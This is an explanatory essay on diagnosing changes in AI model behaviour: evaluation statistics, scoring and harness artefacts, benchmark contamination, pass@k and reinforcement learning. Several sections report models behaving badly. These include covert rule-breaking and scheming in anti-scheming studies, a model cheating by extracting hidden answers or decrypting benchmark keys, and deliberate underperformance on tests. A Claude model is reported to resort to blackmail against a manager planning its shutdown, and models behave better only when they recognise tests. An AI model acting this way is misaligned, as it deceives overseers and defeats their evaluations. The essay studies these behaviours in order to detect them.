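With a visible fallback, users at least know that another model has answered. For its first two days, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that gave no such notice. It applied to requests about building frontier language models, such as designing a pre-training pipeline, infrastructure for training on many machines, or specialised chips.

*Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, quotes the original system card on how Anthropic could make the model less effective. It could modify the prompt, add steering vectors, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of techniques that includes LoRA. Anthropic announced the limits in the card but said that users would not see them in operation, so a person who received a weakened answer had no way of knowing it.

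Anthropic set the limits because Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also said that the classifiers were narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. One argument for hiding such a limit is that someone who sees a block can keep rewording the request until it gets through, while someone who gets a mediocre answer may give up.

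Critics objected mostly to the secrecy. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball wrote that "Degrading performance on ML research *without telling the user* is shockingly hostile." DeepLearning.AI's writers opposed the limit even if users were told about it, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software on Windows.

The secrecy also made diagnosis much harder. A researcher who compared Fable 5 with a rival on machine-learning tasks could have recorded a weakness that the model didn't have. With a fallback, a tester can count the diverted requests and estimate q, but here the same model answered under the same name, so there were no diverted requests to count. The methods themselves could also have had side effects, but there is no public evidence that they did.

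Anthropic reversed the policy on June 11. According to the changelog in its system card, the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model, and users receive a notice. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing press reports, writes that the company admitted it had made the "wrong tradeoff". It also reports that the threshold for flagging a request stayed the same. If so, users can now see when a request is wrongly flagged, but the change did not make these mistakes less frequent.

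### Training a model not to scheme

A filter that inspects requests does little when a model misbehaves without being asked to. Developers try to prevent this with training, whose effects also remain in any copy of the weights. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI published one of the most careful studies of such training, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, in September 2025.

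Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developer doesn't share. It is hard to observe directly, so the researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models written principles against such actions and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 simulated situations that differed from those used in training.

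After the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. This roughly thirtyfold reduction in situations not covered in training is a strong argument for the method.

But the trained models also showed more evaluation awareness, writing more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Such awareness may improve a model's behaviour, so the researchers checked for this effect by altering the models' written reasoning. Making a model more aware of the test reduced covert actions, and making it less aware increased them. They concluded that awareness may account for part of the improvement.

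By a rough calculation, greater awareness of being tested could explain the whole fall in covert actions, from 13% to 0.4%, only if the trained model recognised at least 97% of the tests. This assumes that a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that training changed only how often it does so. The covert rate then falls in proportion to the share of runs in which the model is unaware, so that share has to shrink by 97%. The threshold could be lower if the model mainly recognised the tests in which it was most likely to act covertly, and a model may recognise a test without saying so in its output. Still, a moderate rise in awareness could not easily produce a fall this large alone.

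The anti-scheming training may not have caused the rise in awareness. The researchers also examined a reinforcement-learning run without any safety training, and awareness rose there from 2% to 20.6%. The training may still have contributed, because its principles direct a model's attention to deception and oversight, which could well make it more alert to tests.

This comparison shows that awareness can rise a lot without safety training, so a developer who sees it rise after adding safety training can't assume that the safety part caused it. More practice at solving scored tasks may be enough, perhaps because such tasks look like tests and a model does better by working out what the scorer wants.

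The comparison doesn't rule out the anti-scheming training as a cause either, since two different kinds of training can have the same side effect. To separate their effects, a developer would train two copies of one saved model on the same tasks for the same length of time, but include the anti-scheming examples for only one copy. If that copy showed more awareness than the other, by more than the variation between repeated runs, the difference would be the effect of the safety training.

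## Ruling out artefacts of scoring and testing

A test result can change even though the model's abilities and habits have not. The apparent change is then a testing artefact, produced by the test or its scoring. It makes sense to rule out chance first, because that takes only arithmetic, whereas showing that a model didn't recognise a test is very hard.

### Chance

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 prompts and gets 20 harmful answers. The developer then attaches an adapter, repeats the test and gets 32. This 60% increase looks like a serious side effect.

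The two rates are 2.0% and 3.2%, a difference of 1.2 points. For rates p₁ and p₂, each measured in n independent trials, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

which comes to 0.71 points here. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about −0.2 to 2.6 points. The result is compatible with no change at all, but also with a harmful rate that has more than doubled. The developer can't conclude that the adapter is harmful or that it is harmless, because the test was too small. With 4,000 prompts before and after, the same two rates would give an interval of 0.5 to 1.9 points, which excludes zero.

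The formula treats every answer as independent. A developer who asks eight questions 125 times each also collects 1,000 answers, but the answers show only how the model behaves on those eight questions. For a claim about the model's general behaviour, the number of different questions matters more than the number of answers.

A result of zero needs its own formula. If a behaviour has a true rate p, the chance of not seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

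p = 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer who sees no harmful answers in 300 trials can therefore still have a model that gives them 1% of the time. In a product that handles a million requests a day, that would be 10,000 harmful answers daily. The rule also applies to the 2,826 Fable 5.1 responses that contained no successful attack. They are compatible with a true rate of about 0.1%, and only for attacks like those in the test.

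Testing with more prompts doesn't reduce variation between training runs. Each run starts from a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the examples. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models with the same training data and settings but different seeds could show either a sudden jump or steady improvement as size increased. A developer who compares one fine-tuned model with one control may therefore be measuring a difference caused by the seeds rather than by the fine-tuning.

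The remedy is to repeat the training with several seeds, both with and without the suspected change. With three runs of each, if the change has no effect, the chance that all three runs with it score higher than all three without it is 1 in 20. With one run of each, the chance is 1 in 2, however many prompts the developer uses.

Testing many behaviours at once also produces false alarms. If a developer checks 100 behaviours with 95% intervals, about five will seem to have changed even if the add-on did nothing. With 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Browsing transcripts for anything odd has the same problem, and nobody knows how many behaviours the reader has checked. Demanding stronger evidence for each behaviour reduces false alarms but makes small, real effects easier to miss. It is usually better to retest any apparent changes from the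 first round on new prompts.

### All-or-nothing scoring

A difference too large to be due to chance can still come from the scoring rule. Researchers disagree about how far this explains the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues described in 2022, such as three-digit addition, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score can create these jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the jumps appear with scores such as exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. But the probability the model gives each correct token (a word or piece of a word) improves smoothly with size.

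Suppose, for example, that a task has 30 steps and the answer counts only if all 30 are right. If each step independently has probability a of being right, the task succeeds with probability a³⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

The model was already getting 95% of the steps right in the second row, though the right-hand column alone might suggest that it suddenly learned the task between the second row and the third. An add-on that raised per-step accuracy by four percentage points would produce this jump, and one that lowered it by the same amount would make the model appear to have lost the ability.

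The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done, since a product that succeeds 74% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 21%. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that all-or-nothing scores are illegitimate. They argued that if a smoother score would have let researchers predict the improvement, the ability isn't emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense.

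Later work suggests that scoring explains some jumps but not all. Du and colleagues compared models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. They found that certain abilities appeared when the loss fell to a threshold, and that the threshold remained when they used continuous scores. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

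The experiments with seeds may explain some of these jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found that repeated runs often split into those that had learned a skill and those that had not, with few in between. This split could remain visible when the researchers used a continuous loss. As models got larger, more runs succeeded, until most did. If 20% of runs succeed at one size and 80% at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size will often see a jump, even though the probability of success changed gradually. The evidence comes from toy models and from larger models that the researchers partly reset and retrained, because training a large model from scratch many times costs too much.

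However, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes a re-analysis of 5,755 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The re-analysis found no sharp transition on any of its twelve benchmarks. The two findings may be compatible. If each model acquires a skill abruptly but at a different point, the average over thousands of models will rise gradually, even though someone diagnosing a single model would still see an abrupt change.

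A developer can easily check whether the scoring rule caused a jump in performance after an add-on by keeping the answers from before and after the change and scoring both sets again with partial credit. If the jump turns into a small improvement, the add-on probably made the model somewhat more reliable at something it could mostly do already. If the jump remains, the scoring rule didn't cause it. The same check is useful for harmful behaviour, because graders often count an answer as harmful only when its score passes a threshold, so a slight change in score can look like a new behaviour.

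### The software that runs the test

Even with a fixed scoring rule, a model's score can depend heavily on the harness. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both published on the same day.

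The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The model carries forward only the notes it writes, not its earlier hidden reasoning. This score measures how Astra compares with other models under equal, minimal conditions. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue from them (compaction). This score measures how well Astra plays with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it.

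The headline figures also differ in how much reasoning the testers asked for. The full results separate the two effects.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the adapter adds 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and 80 at low effort. Effort appears to matter enormously if only the Standard harness is tested, but hardly at all if only the adapter is. The effect of one setting depends on another, so testing a single setting in a single harness can mislead.

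OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

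Bigio and Sanders ran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction switched on, and its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but it uses these settings in its own products. ARC Prize also has a good reason for its minimal harness, because companies could otherwise compete on software instead of models.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate an improvement. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after Astra's launch set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement but 37 points smaller than the popular comparison suggested. A developer testing an add-on should likewise keep the harness, its version and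 its settings the same before and after adding it.

### Leaked answers and faulty tasks

The test questions can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model has to fix a bug, and hidden automated tests check whether the fix works. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

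They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems (about 82). Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description. One imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name for the function failed. Other tests checked for extra features. For example, one problem described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems were sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

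Faulty tasks should hold every model's score down, but they become misleading when a model has seen the answers in training, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the software had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

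OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Another model judged how much they revealed, and OpenAI checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answers away. All three models could reproduce some original fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's identification number.

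Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. Leaked answers could therefore have affected scores enough to matter, though this doesn't prove that they caused the rise. A developer could be misled about an add-on in the same way. If the fine-tuning data includes public code with the fixes in it, the score may rise without any improvement in programming.

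OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, yet the best models passed 80.3% of all tasks. If 30% are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if they also passed every sound one. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, so faulty tasks can raise a score as well as lower it.

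Answers can also leak during the test itself. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that the benchmark's answers have spread through papers, blog posts and code sites, where a model with a search tool may come across them. Anthropic also found cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A search tool can therefore raise a score in ways that would not help a user with a new question.

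### Cheating

A model that decrypts the answers has acted to get them, which goes beyond a leak, and testers have to decide how to count the result. Suppose a model solves 50 tasks without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if testers discard the 20 tasks.

In practice the choice can matter far more. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

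| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

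METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the publication, but METR says this requirement did not change its conclusions.

When an add-on raises a score, a developer should therefore read the successful transcripts and count cheating separately. If all three treatments show a similar improvement, cheating probably didn't cause it. If the improvement appears only when cheating counts as success, the add-on has made the model more willing to cheat or better at it, which is a real change in behaviour but not the one the score was meant to measure.

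### Recognising the test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises a test, without breaking any rule. The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often the model mentions in its answer or reasoning that it may be in a test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, mentioned this more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

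Such a count misses unspoken awareness. Researchers can look for that with a linear probe, which learns a weighted sum of a model's intermediate results that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues probed 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that awareness grew predictably with size. A successful probe shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it.

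Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 also tried to measure whether models used their awareness of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

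cheema (2026) quotes these figures from the system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic reported little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The objection is strong because the 43% could include many trivial choices or a few that hid serious misbehaviour, and we can't tell from it what the model would have done if it had thought the situation was real. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges part of the difficulty by listing as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

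Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less capable. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the report's concern that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer could then mistake a drop in effort for a loss of ability.

To measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and see what happens. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model could blackmail a manager who planned to shut it down. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* reports that the model never used blackmail until researchers suppressed internal patterns for ideas such as "fake", and then it sometimes did. The suppression might have disturbed other parts of the model's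 thinking, but the result is good evidence that its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising that the scenario was staged.

A simpler method is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a test environment that tempts a model to cheat, and in some runs told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

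| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence barely affected the older model but greatly reduced cheating in the newer one. The apparent improvement between them was 23 points without the sentence and 46 with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers only one environment. The improvement in real use may be smaller than even 23 points, because Fable 5.2 could have recognised some of the tests without being told.

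## Deciding whether an ability is new or was already there

If an improvement passes these checks, the extended system does perform better. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, connects it to a code interpreter, and finds that it now solves differential equations. The fine-tuning may have taught the model the method. Alternatively, the base model may already have been able to use the method but rarely applied it correctly until fine-tuning made it reliable. A third possibility is that the interpreter solves the equations and the model only has to call it.

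The score could be the same wherever the ability comes from, but the consequences differ. If the base model already had the ability, other products built on it probably have it too, and removing the fine-tuning won't remove it. If the ability comes from the interpreter, any model that can use the interpreter may do just as well.

### How pass@k finds a hidden ability

One way to look for an unreliable ability is to let the model try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

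pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance that it fails all of 100 attempts is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, so its pass@100 is 87%. A tester who tries once will almost always conclude that the model can't solve the problem.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning but solved afterwards. The first test had used only one answer per problem, built by choosing the most probable token at each step. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29.

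Testers don't know p, so they collect n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n include no correct one. The testers then average the result over all problems.

Testers need the results for each problem separately because an average success rate doesn't show whether more attempts would help. A model that averages 2% might have a 2% chance of solving every problem, in which case it would solve about 87% of them within 100 attempts. But if it always solves two problems in 100 and never solves the rest, more attempts would not help.

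Lucky guesses are another difficulty. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. For such problems, researchers have to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Guessing matters much less in programming, where a solution usually has to pass a set of tests.

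### What reinforcement learning adds

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths problems held back from training.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
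|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate of single attempts, but the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model when each had 256 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems within 1,024 attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

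Guessing doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning for 25 school maths problems that it had rarely answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also tested a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. It beat its base model at both low and high k, so some kinds of training appear to teach new methods.

Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) extended the finding to agents in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*. They gave 14 base models and their released, trained versions up to 128 attempts at tasks that require tools. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a base model from Google's Gemma family solved 88% of the tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the trained version. However, the trained version solved 26% of the tasks on every attempt, while the base model solved none that reliably. The companies that released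 these models don't fully disclose how they trained them, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of these differences.

Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can't add abilities and only selects among solutions the base model already had. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes supporting evidence that such training materially changes fewer than 3% of the token positions in an answer, and that the token it promotes was always among the base model's five most likely choices.

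If a solution depends on ten choices and the base model makes each one correctly 20% of the time, it finds the whole solution about once in ten million attempts. A tester who sampled 1,024 attempts would almost certainly never see it. Training that made each correct choice nearly certain would give the model an ability that is new in practice, even though the solution contains no tokens unfamiliar to the base model.

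Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, provide the clearest evidence that an ability can be new. They invented a programming language and used it to write puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. A 2% success rate would have produced about 256 successes in those 12,800 attempts.

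Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on these puzzles for a simple reason. The method compares several answers to the same problem and gives each an advantage of

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation),

where r is the answer's score and the other two terms come from the whole group. If every answer scores zero, none is better than the mean and the model has nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, and then switched to a pass-or-fail score. The model stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. The method didn't work everywhere. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never produced a full solution.

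Results on combining known skills are mixed. After Sun and colleagues trained a model on separate kinds of bouncing-ball simulation, its success on combinations it had not practised rose from near zero to 60–70%, but stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. *OMEGA* (2025) had found that maths skills learned separately mostly did not combine. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to combine skills only if earlier fine-tuning had included some combined problems. It notes a tension with work by Yuan and colleagues, who saw models learn to combine skills without such fine-tuning.

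The type of task explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly used maths and programming, which are common in pre-training data, while Sun and colleagues used puzzles that no model could have seen. Results also vary on familiar tasks. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a 32-billion-parameter model that stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME at every k tested, although the 7-billion-parameter version did not. The paper includes the caveat that pass@k depends on the sampling settings.

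Training length matters too, but not by itself. Advocates of prolonged training, known as ProRL, report that it can enable a model to solve problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. Yet in Yue and colleagues' experiment, more training steps reduced the number of problems solved at high k. Sun and colleagues' model made almost no progress in as many steps as the longest run in the table. For problems the model can't solve, extra training seems to help only if the scoring can reward progress towards a solution.

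This makes it risky to predict a long run from a short one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team whose base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and whose trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a longer run because of this result. That may have been a sensible use of its budget, but the team acknowledges that it hadn't tested the ProRL method.

When a model improves moderately at maths or programming after ordinary reinforcement learning, the best first guess is that the base model could already do the task sometimes. A new ability is much more plausible when the tasks are unfamiliar and the training gives partial credit.

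### Giving the old version a fair chance

Repeated attempts won't reveal an ability if the prompt or the software prevents the model from using it. Elicitation means finding the conditions under which a model shows what it can do. A tester can write better prompts, include a few worked examples, lightly fine-tune the old version, or give it the same tools as the new one.

Oh and colleagues gave eight base models a simple system prompt and used more forgiving rules for reading their tool calls. On a test of calling software functions, average pass@32 rose from 15% to 49%. On another agent test, where the models already did well, the score barely changed. Without these changes, a tester could have mistaken trouble with the format for an inability to use tools.

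The trained models performed worse with the same harness, so a tester should compare the two versions both under identical conditions and under those that suit each best. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave their base models no worked examples, so these models may have been able to solve even more than the results suggest.

Worked examples and fine-tuning can also teach the ability they are meant to reveal. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply several text transformations in sequence. Brief supervised training on such combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%, even at twice the training budget. The 40% is not evidence that the base model already had the ability, because the supervised training included that skill.

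Fine-tuning on examples that show only the format of an answer is less likely to teach the model the ability being tested. If a few dozen such examples, from unrelated tasks, are enough to produce the ability, the model probably had it already. If the model succeeds only after training on thousands of solved problems of the same kind, the fine-tuning probably taught it the ability.

To check whether tools explain an improvement, the tester needs four runs: the old and new versions, each with and without the tools. If both versions fail without the tools and do equally well with them, the tools explain the improvement. If only the new version does better with the tools, it has become better at using them. A comparison means little unless both versions have the same tools. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness.

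### Three claims from 2026

Whether an ability is new is a separate question from whether anyone trained the model to have it. A model could acquire a new ability through deliberate training, or display an old one that nobody meant to teach. A developer has to compare versions of the model to show that an ability is new, and examine the training data and rewards to show that nobody trained it.

Anthropic said in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that it had not explicitly trained the model's cybersecurity skills, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported this as the stronger claim that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks. Under Anthropic's wording, the model could have learned security skills from training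 meant for other purposes. Pre-training text contains a great deal about security, and a model that practises finding bugs will also learn to find some that an attacker could exploit.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the training data. UK AISI did confirm the skill itself, finding that Mythos Preview could carry out attacks with several stages when testers directed it to and gave it network access. AISI called the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly, which sounds more like a large improvement in existing skills than a new one. Weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which AISI considered the most capable model on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Mythos Preview's skills were therefore not peculiar to one company's training, though GPT-5.5's results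 don't show what Anthropic trained its model to do.

Deciding whether a particular attack was new requires a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model, using the same tools and many attempts. Pass@k is especially important here because an attacker can often run an exploit to see whether it works, so a model that succeeds 2% of the time may already be good enough for them.

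Anthropic claimed, in an announcement quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, that Claude Fable 5.2 was substantially better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it had never been explicitly trained to do. In a video, robots controlled by the model solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 beat other frontier models that used the same harness, as well as most systems built specifically for robots.

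The shared harness makes it less likely that better software explains the lead over other general models. But calling the model "better" implies that earlier Claude models could already control robots to some extent. A model facing a new task may also have experience with other robotics tasks, and practice at opening jars could help it unscrew a bottle cap. The video shows that the tasks are possible, but without a count of failed attempts we can't tell how reliable the model is. A stronger test would use unfamiliar movements and give Fable 5.1 the same cameras, controls and number of attempts.

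The third claim came from outside the companies. In a blog post on November 2, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators reported that GPT-6 Astra could read and edit other models' weights. According to the Hindustan Times, Astra worked out from one model's weights that the model had learned to play the video game Pong. It also fixed a known bug in a small language model by changing its weights, which raised the model's maths test score sixfold. Astra also wrote the weights for a model that plays Go.

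Fazl Barez, the Oxford researcher who co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside*, thinks these abilities probably emerged only because Astra's training included experiments in which people had done the same thing. If he is right, the skill may still be useful, since people also learn methods from published work. But it would have come from training, and it would not be evidence that Astra had invented a way to understand neural networks. The edited models were also thousands of times smaller than Astra, so its success with them is little evidence that it could repair a model of its own size.

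Pong is a common example in machine learning, so Astra may have recognised it from the size and layout of the network. Researchers could test this by shuffling the weights while keeping the layout. If Astra still answered "Pong", it hadn't relied much on the weights. They could also use networks trained on newly invented games, and give an older model the same analysis tools. In the small model, fixing a bug raised the maths score sixfold. The fix can hardly have taught the model much mathematics, so it probably uncovered an ability that the bug had blocked.

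### What a convincing claim must show

A developer who claims a new ability should show that the old version fails even with the same tools, suitable prompts and many attempts. The test problems should be new to both versions, and someone should check that the successes didn't come from guesses or leaked answers. The new version should succeed often enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

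The number of attempts should depend on how people could use the ability. An ability that succeeds too rarely to show up in 300 attempts may not matter to a customer who needs the right answer the first time, but it could still help an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

If the developer also claims that nobody trained the ability, their search of the training data has to go beyond the name of the task and cover published examples of the method, practice on closely related tasks, and rewards for the smaller skills that make up the ability. Ideally, the developer would also train a copy of the model without the most closely related material and show that the ability still appears.

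## Finding which component changed the behaviour

Once a developer knows that a change in behaviour is real, the next step is to find which component caused it. A single product update can combine new training, a reworded system prompt, a different memory feature and faster server code. The basic method is to remove or restore these parts one at a time and measure what happens. This is harder when a fault appears only occasionally or the parts affect each other.

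### Reproducing the fault and restoring the old version

The developer first records the exact inputs that produced the fault, along with everything else that could have affected the answer. This includes the earlier conversation, the memory, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the model and harness versions, and which server handled the request. A user's screenshot usually lacks most of these details.

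Next, the developer runs the saved inputs many times and counts how often the fault appears. This rate determines how much testing the rest of the search needs. By the rule of three, it takes about 20 clean runs to show that a fault with a 15% rate has gone, and about 150 for a fault with a 2% rate.

The developer then restores the whole previous version (a rollback) and repeats the test, alternating between old and new so that both run under the same conditions. If the old version now has the fault too, the update probably didn't cause it. If the fault disappears, the cause lies in the difference between the versions. In a live product, a rollback also protects users during the search. But it undoes every change at once, so it can't show which one caused the fault.

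To narrow down the cause, the developer can remove one change from the new version (ablation) to see whether the fault depends on it. They can also add one change to the old version to see whether it is enough to cause the fault. Ablation alone can miss a cause because, if either of two instructions is enough to provoke the behaviour, deleting just one has no effect and both appear harmless.

A developer can test the effect of a line in a prompt by deleting it, which takes seconds, but testing the effect of one part of the training means training the model again without it, preferably with several random seeds.

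### Searching a long list of changes

Software engineers have a faster method for long lists of changes. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes how a new release of GDB, a tool for finding faults in programs, no longer worked with Zeller's own software. The release had changed 178,000 lines of code. His automated search, called delta debugging, found the responsible change within a few hours.

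Investigators can find the change that caused a fault by applying half of the changes to the old version and testing the result. If the fault appears, they continue within that half. Otherwise, they test the other half. They keep splitting whichever half fails until one change remains. If one of 64 changes causes the fault, this takes six rounds of at most two tests each, whereas testing every change separately could take 64 tests.

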